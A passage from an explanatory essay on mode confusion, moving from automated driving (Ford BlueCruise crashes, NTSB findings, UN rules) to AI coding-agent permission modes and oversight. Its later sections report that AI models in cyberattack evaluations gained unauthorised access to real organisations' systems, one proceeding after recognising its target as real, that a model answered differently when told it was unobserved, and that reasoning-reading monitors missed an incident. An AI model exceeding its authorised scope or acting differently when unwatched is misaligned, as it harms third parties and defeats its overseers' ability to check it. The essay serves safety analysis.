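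Some drivers accidentally switched off Level 2. Others were confused about the mode after they left Level 3, or did not know which mode was active. The controls may have contributed, because drivers could leave Level 2 by braking but had to hold down two buttons to leave Level 3. The researchers had told them not to use the brake or steering wheel at Level 3, for safety reasons.

Earlier studies support this. According to Kim and colleagues, Feldhütter and co-workers found more mode errors when drivers alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than when they had only Level 2. Wilson and co-workers observed drivers who thought the car was in automated mode when they were driving it themselves. Novakazi et al. (2025) describe the opposite mistake, thinking a level is off when it is active, which Degani made with his cruise control.

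A passenger does not necessarily help the driver keep track of whether driver assistance is on. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a road study with a Tesla, an experimenter asked a driver to turn Autopilot, the car's Level 2 system, back on. The driver had thought it was already on. The front passenger then asked whether Autopilot had steered through the winding stretch they had just passed, so evidently the passenger couldn't tell either.

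Eight groups in that study (44%) discussed problems in dealing with the automation. This figure doesn't measure how common mode confusion is, because it includes other problems and leaves out confusion that nobody noticed. Small samples also make rates uncertain. If four of 16 drivers made a particular error, the true share among similar drivers could plausibly be from 10% to 50%. These studies are good evidence that ordinary drivers mistake the mode, but they only weakly indicate how often this happens.

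Measuring the error is also difficult. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch report on testing the displays and controls of automated cars, reviews several methods. A driver who takes over slowly may be confused about the mode, tired or inattentive. Questionnaires capture what drivers think, but drivers may misread the questions. One of the methods combines a test of what drivers know about the system with recordings of where they look and how they drive.

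### Knowing the mode but misjudging the system

A driver can read the icon correctly and still be wrong about what the car will do. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* likewise distinguishes knowing how the automation works from knowing its state at a particular moment.

An interview study that Kim and colleagues cite found that the good performance of a Level 2 system led participants to conclude that they were not responsible for driving. The NTSB cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by manufacturer. All these systems required supervision, so the difference probably comes partly from their design or marketing, though different makes may also attract different drivers.

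Some limits are hard for a driver to discover. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges wrongly detected as cars. The owner's manual warned that the system was not a crash avoidance system but did not mention this limit. A driver who had often seen the car slow down behind moving traffic could reasonably expect it to do the same for a stopped car.

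### San Antonio, 2024

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at almost 75 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the Honda's driver died.

The Ford's driver told police that BlueCruise was engaged, so this was not a case of mode confusion. The mode display seems to have worked. Earlier in the trip, the system had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required and displayed an alert, and each time it detected his hands on the wheel within two seconds.

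A camera on the steering column tracked where he was looking. During the last five seconds, he looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. The screen was probably showing directions to a charging station. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system gave no alert in those five seconds and rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

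Ford had defined distraction as looking away continuously for more than five seconds, and in most cases a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. Under this rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the time, without an alert. At 75 mph, the car covers about 530 feet in 4.8 seconds. The camera detected the short glances correctly, but they were sufficient under Ford's rule, so a more accurate camera would not have helped.

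The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives cars safety ratings, has stricter criteria for its top scores.

| Driver's behaviour | Ford's system in the 2022 car | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Detected after a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
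| Looking at a phone at the top of the steering wheel | Counts as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

The driver had also received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for either five or eight seconds. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, including the final four. That exceeds Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds, although looking at the road for two seconds in between would have reset the count. But he had already gone back to the screen after two alerts, so a third might not have kept his eyes on the road for long.

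The last row of the table comes from another fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later. The driver was impaired by alcohol, drove at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and was probably using her phone. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car, with a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. The camera captured his eyes but not the phone, so the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen whenever he looked at the phone.

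The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. It asked Ford to add warnings for accumulated short glances away from the road and to make its system distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone. It also wants the US road safety regulator to require such monitoring in all new Level 2 cars.

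### The UN rules

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed but need supervision. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver remains responsible and the assistance must not reduce her control over the vehicle. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function.

Amendments to Regulation 171 have permitted more automation while tightening the monitoring of drivers. One set, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted, allows manoeuvres that the system starts by itself and lets manufacturers leave out some requests to hold the wheel. The same source summarises a draft supplement that would revise the criteria for judging whether the driver is watching the road and the rules for hands-free driving on highway-like roads.

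A further proposal would strengthen the monitoring and the warnings to disengaged drivers, and extend system-initiated manoeuvres beyond highways. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) dates the proposal to April 2026 and lists it as under formal review. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that when a UN working party adopted the draft, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that the hands-off provisions would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

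The San Antonio case supports Norway's concern. Once a driver may take her hands off the wheel, the car has to use her eyes to check whether she is paying attention. Its ability to detect distraction then depends heavily on how long a glance at the road must last to count as attention. The EU has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new models since 2024, and the requirement applies to all new cars from July 2026.

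### Who outside the car can tell

After a crash, the police may be unable to find out whether the automation was on. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established that the two cars were in BlueCruise mode. US rules don't require cars to record whether the automation is on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators.

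Mercedes-Benz has developed turquoise lamps that light up at the front and rear of the car when Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, is active. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Mercedes-Benz Adds Turquoise Lights to Signal When Drive Pilot is Engaged*, the company wants the lamps to show other drivers and police that the system is on. An officer who sees someone looking at a phone could tell whether the car is driving itself. The lamps presumably take their signal from the same system as the dashboard, so a fault in that system could mislead people outside the car as well as the driver.

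| Place | Permission | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| California | Testing on freeways | Initially two years, from December 2023 |
| Nevada | Production cars from model year 2026 | Until the law changes |
| Germany | Testing nationwide | Initially until July 2028 |

Mercedes-Benz (2023) announced the two American approvals for turquoise lamps. Autocar's *Mercedes to use turquoise lights for self-driving cars* reports that California's approval was limited to two years, so it would have expired around the end of 2025 without a renewal. The German approval dates from March 2025, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Automated driving in Germany* (2025). AutoVision News reported that when the company received the American approvals, it said that the United States, China and the UN's vehicle rules all lacked a general framework for turquoise lamps on production cars.

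There seems to be no independent evidence that other drivers or police understand the lamps or act on them. Electronic Design's *How to Tell When a Mercedes-Benz Vehicle is Driving Itself* reports that turquoise does better than other colours on physiological and psychological measures, and that an SAE recommended practice also describes the colour for this purpose. These are reasons to choose turquoise, but they don't show that people know what the lamps mean. The lamps also leave out the cars in which supervision matters most, because they would stay off when a Level 2 system like BlueCruise is in use, just as they would during manual driving.

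## Permission modes, instructions and test settings of AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to know what it may do without asking her, just as a driver has to know whether her car is steering itself. Coding agents show part of this on screen, usually as the name of a permission mode. Other settings matter just as much, and everyone involved can be wrong about them. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that test machines it had believed were offline were connected to the internet.

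### What governs an agent

An agent of this kind combines a language model, which produces text, with software that carries out some of that text as actions. If the model writes a command to delete a file, the software can run it, refuse it or ask the user. Four settings largely determine the result:

- The instructions are text that the model receives. They include the system prompt, which the developer writes, and the user's own messages. They influence what the model attempts but can't block anything.
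- The tools are the kinds of action the software offers, such as reading files or running commands.
- The permission mode determines which actions need approval, and from whom.
- Network access and other limits determine what a command can reach once it runs. Developers often set them with a sandbox, an enclosed environment for running commands.

An instruction not to go online and a blocked connection may look the same for weeks, until the model tries to connect.

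### The status bar in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the active mode in a status bar. The table simplifies Anthropic's documentation, which lists more exceptions for especially sensitive files and commands.

| Label in the status bar | Editing a file in the project | Running a command that uses the network |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode on | Asks the user | Asks the user |
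| Accept edits on | Goes ahead | Asks the user |
| Plan mode on | Normally waits until the user approves a plan | Normally needs approval from a second model or the user |
| Auto mode on | Goes ahead | A second model reviews it |
| Don't ask on | Refuses, unless a rule allows it | Refuses, unless a rule allows it |
| Bypass permissions on | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Some of the labels are easy to misread. "Accept edits" also covers commands that delete or move files in the project. In "Don't ask" mode, the software refuses whatever it would otherwise have asked about, but a supervisor could take the label to mean that everything runs without a question.

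Pressing Shift+Tab switches the agent to the next mode in a cycle. If the user has enabled both optional modes, bypass permissions comes just before auto, so someone who wants auto mode but stops one press early turns off nearly all the checks. When a finished plan is waiting for approval, Shift+Tab instead approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who only wants to leave plan mode has to press Escape first.

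The starting mode has also changed. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask before every file write and shell command (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code normally start in auto mode. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this happens, but a user who misses it may think the agent is not asking questions because it has not yet tried anything that needs approval.

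### What the mode label leaves out

In plan mode the software normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. But in a terminal session where bypass permissions is available, it only tells the model not to edit, and any edit the model attempts still runs. The documentation gives a single label, "plan mode on", for both situations. That display is inadequate by Degani and Heymann's criterion, because the same attempted edit is blocked in one state and runs in the other, and the label is the same in both.

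A restriction that the user typed can also disappear. Suppose she writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes. In auto mode, the reviewing model treats this as a ban, but it finds the ban by rereading the conversation before each check. When the software shortens a long conversation, it may remove that message and the ban with it, even though the mode stays the same. For any restriction the user needs to guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software enforces separately.

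Supervisors who read the settings file instead of the display can also be misled about which mode is in force. If the file sets bypass permissions for a session in Anthropic's cloud, the software silently ignores that setting and uses the mode shown in its menu.

### Codex and its two settings

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for access and approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, the sandbox mode limits what commands can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. Of the common sandbox modes, OpenAI says that read-only stops the agent from editing files or running commands without approval, workspace-write lets it do both within the project, and full access removes the boundaries.

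A user needs to know both the approval setting and the access setting to judge the risk. In read-only mode, an agent that never asks for approval can only read files, but with full access it can change files anywhere and use the network. According to OpenAI, the permissions menu in the Codex app offers "Default permissions", "Full access" and "Custom". "Custom" uses a configuration file, so a user can't tell from the name what the agent may do.

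A third setting, automatic review, has another agent decide on many of the requests that would otherwise go to the user. The sandbox limits stay the same, and the app lists each review with a result such as "Approved" or "Denied". A user who relied on being asked would have to read that list to find out what the reviewer had approved.

Codex keeps the network off by default for commands on the user's computer, but the model can still search a stored index of web pages. Text from the web can therefore reach the model while the network is off, and OpenAI advises users to treat that text as untrusted.

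Users can test some of these limits. Codex has a command that runs a program inside the sandbox, so a user can try to open a connection and see whether it fails. Claude Code's documentation describes a similar test to find out which model reviews actions. The user has the agent run a harmless command, then checks a log to see which model received the review request. These tests record what the software actually does, which can differ from the setting shown on a label. At Three Mile Island, the control panel indicated that a valve had been signaled to close, but the valve was stuck open.

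A user could also ask the agent which mode it is in or whether it has network access. The answer may be right, but it is not independent evidence, because the model usually generates it from the text it has received. If the system prompt wrongly lists the network as off, the model will probably repeat the mistake. The status bar is better evidence because it comes from the surrounding software, which also applies the mode. A fault in that software could still make both the label and the enforcement wrong.

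### Grok's published instructions

People outside a company normally can't read the system prompt of its agent. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after an incident in May 2025. Grok had started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI stated that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and circumvented the company's review. It also promised tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring.

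Outsiders could then read the instructions, compare versions and object to particular lines. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, readers found an instruction in its published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and they could see xAI remove the instruction.

Publishing Grok's prompt could not prove that Grok was running on the published text. If staff copy the approved prompt to GitHub, an unauthorised change to the running system does not alter the public copy, and an unauthorised change had caused the problem in May. Other software can also add text to the prompt before it reaches the model. xAI said that a change to code upstream of the bot had caused the July messages by making it echo users' posts, including extremist ones. A prompt also reveals little about how the company trained the model.

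Outsiders could ask Grok for its prompt and compare the answer with the version on GitHub. A clear difference would be a good reason to question xAI, but the model might misquote the prompt or have instructions to withhold part of it. An auditor with access to the running system could provide much stronger evidence. In May, users noticed the problem from Grok's replies, without seeing any of its settings.

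### The test machines that were online

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can carry out cyberattacks. The model has to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such tests.

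Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The company believed this, but the machines set up by its evaluation partner, Irregular, had a working connection. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and writes that neither knew about the connection. The prompt matched what the staff expected, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

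Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one of its own, which led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs had led to unauthorised access. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a seventh run, from January 2026, which the first search had missed, so the problem had existed for about half a year before the July review. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July disclosure had not noticed anything either.

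Anthropic lists several checks that could have exposed the problem sooner: testing every possible route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs during the runs, and reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a weak substitute for testing the connection. With six such runs among 141,006, someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six, and would have had to read about 15,400 for an even chance. Other transcripts may have contained harmless signs of the connection, which would improve the odds. Trying to load a public web page from a test machine takes seconds and could have shown that the machine was online before any model used it. A failed attempt would prove less, because another route might still be open.

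Irregular has an interest in how others see the incidents, but its account agrees on the main point. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company writes that it had unintentionally made internet access available, and that it plans to document each test's setup and agree it with customers. It also reports a different setup error, in which its engineers invented a company name for one exercise and their background check missed a real website with the same name. Irregular now wants to repeat such checks before each run, since someone can register a matching name after the first check.

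Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to contain instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the claim becomes false and may lead a model to treat real systems as simulated ones. The instruction would still apply, but it only works if the model follows it.

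### What the models wrote about their situation

In July, based on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' mistaken belief that everything they encountered was simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had stated.

The experiments focused on Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted it from points in the transcript and changed the evidence to show more clearly that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Its answers to later questions were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer.

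When the researchers showed separate copies of the same model individual results from the run, without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. This suggests that a second reader can help even if it is another copy of the same model, provided it doesn't start from the same history.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. Like the Royal Majesty's position alarm, these monitors relied on the same source as what they were checking. The reviewing model from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. New monitors that can block an action before it runs reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but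 Anthropic built them after learning of the incidents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate.

Correct information about the network would not have prevented every incident. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

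### Requirements for showing an agent's mode

Engineers already have requirements for displaying the state of automation, though mostly for machines other than coding agents. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 sources in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*. They started from a NASA standard that lists showing the automation's status and notifying people of a mode change as separate requirements. This distinction matters for coding agents because a status bar meets the first requirement but may not attract the attention of someone reading code elsewhere on the screen. The taxonomy's categories fitted 412 of another 448 requirements, but this doesn't show whether displays that meet the requirements prevent mistakes.

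Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that critical signals differ from others in several ways, such as colour, shape and sound. Claude Code's labels "don't ask on" and "bypass permissions on" fall short of this in one respect, because they have the same double-arrow symbol even though the first mode blocks actions that the second allows. Jalaeian and colleagues revised their rules after 21 practitioners used them to assess various designs, but those trials did not measure whether users of the designs made fewer errors.

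There is little evidence about mode confusion among users of coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their labels and settings without reporting how often people misread them, and neither design paper tested such agents. Studies of pilots and drivers make mode confusion plausible here too, but supervising a coding agent is different work. A user can usually stop to read the screen, and a permission prompt pauses the action until she answers. But she may also leave an agent to work alone for a long time; the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

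Researchers could borrow a method from the flight simulator by interrupting a session, hiding the status bar, and asking the user which mode is active and whether a particular command would run without approval. They would need both questions because a user who correctly remembers "plan mode on" may still be wrong about whether the software will block an edit.
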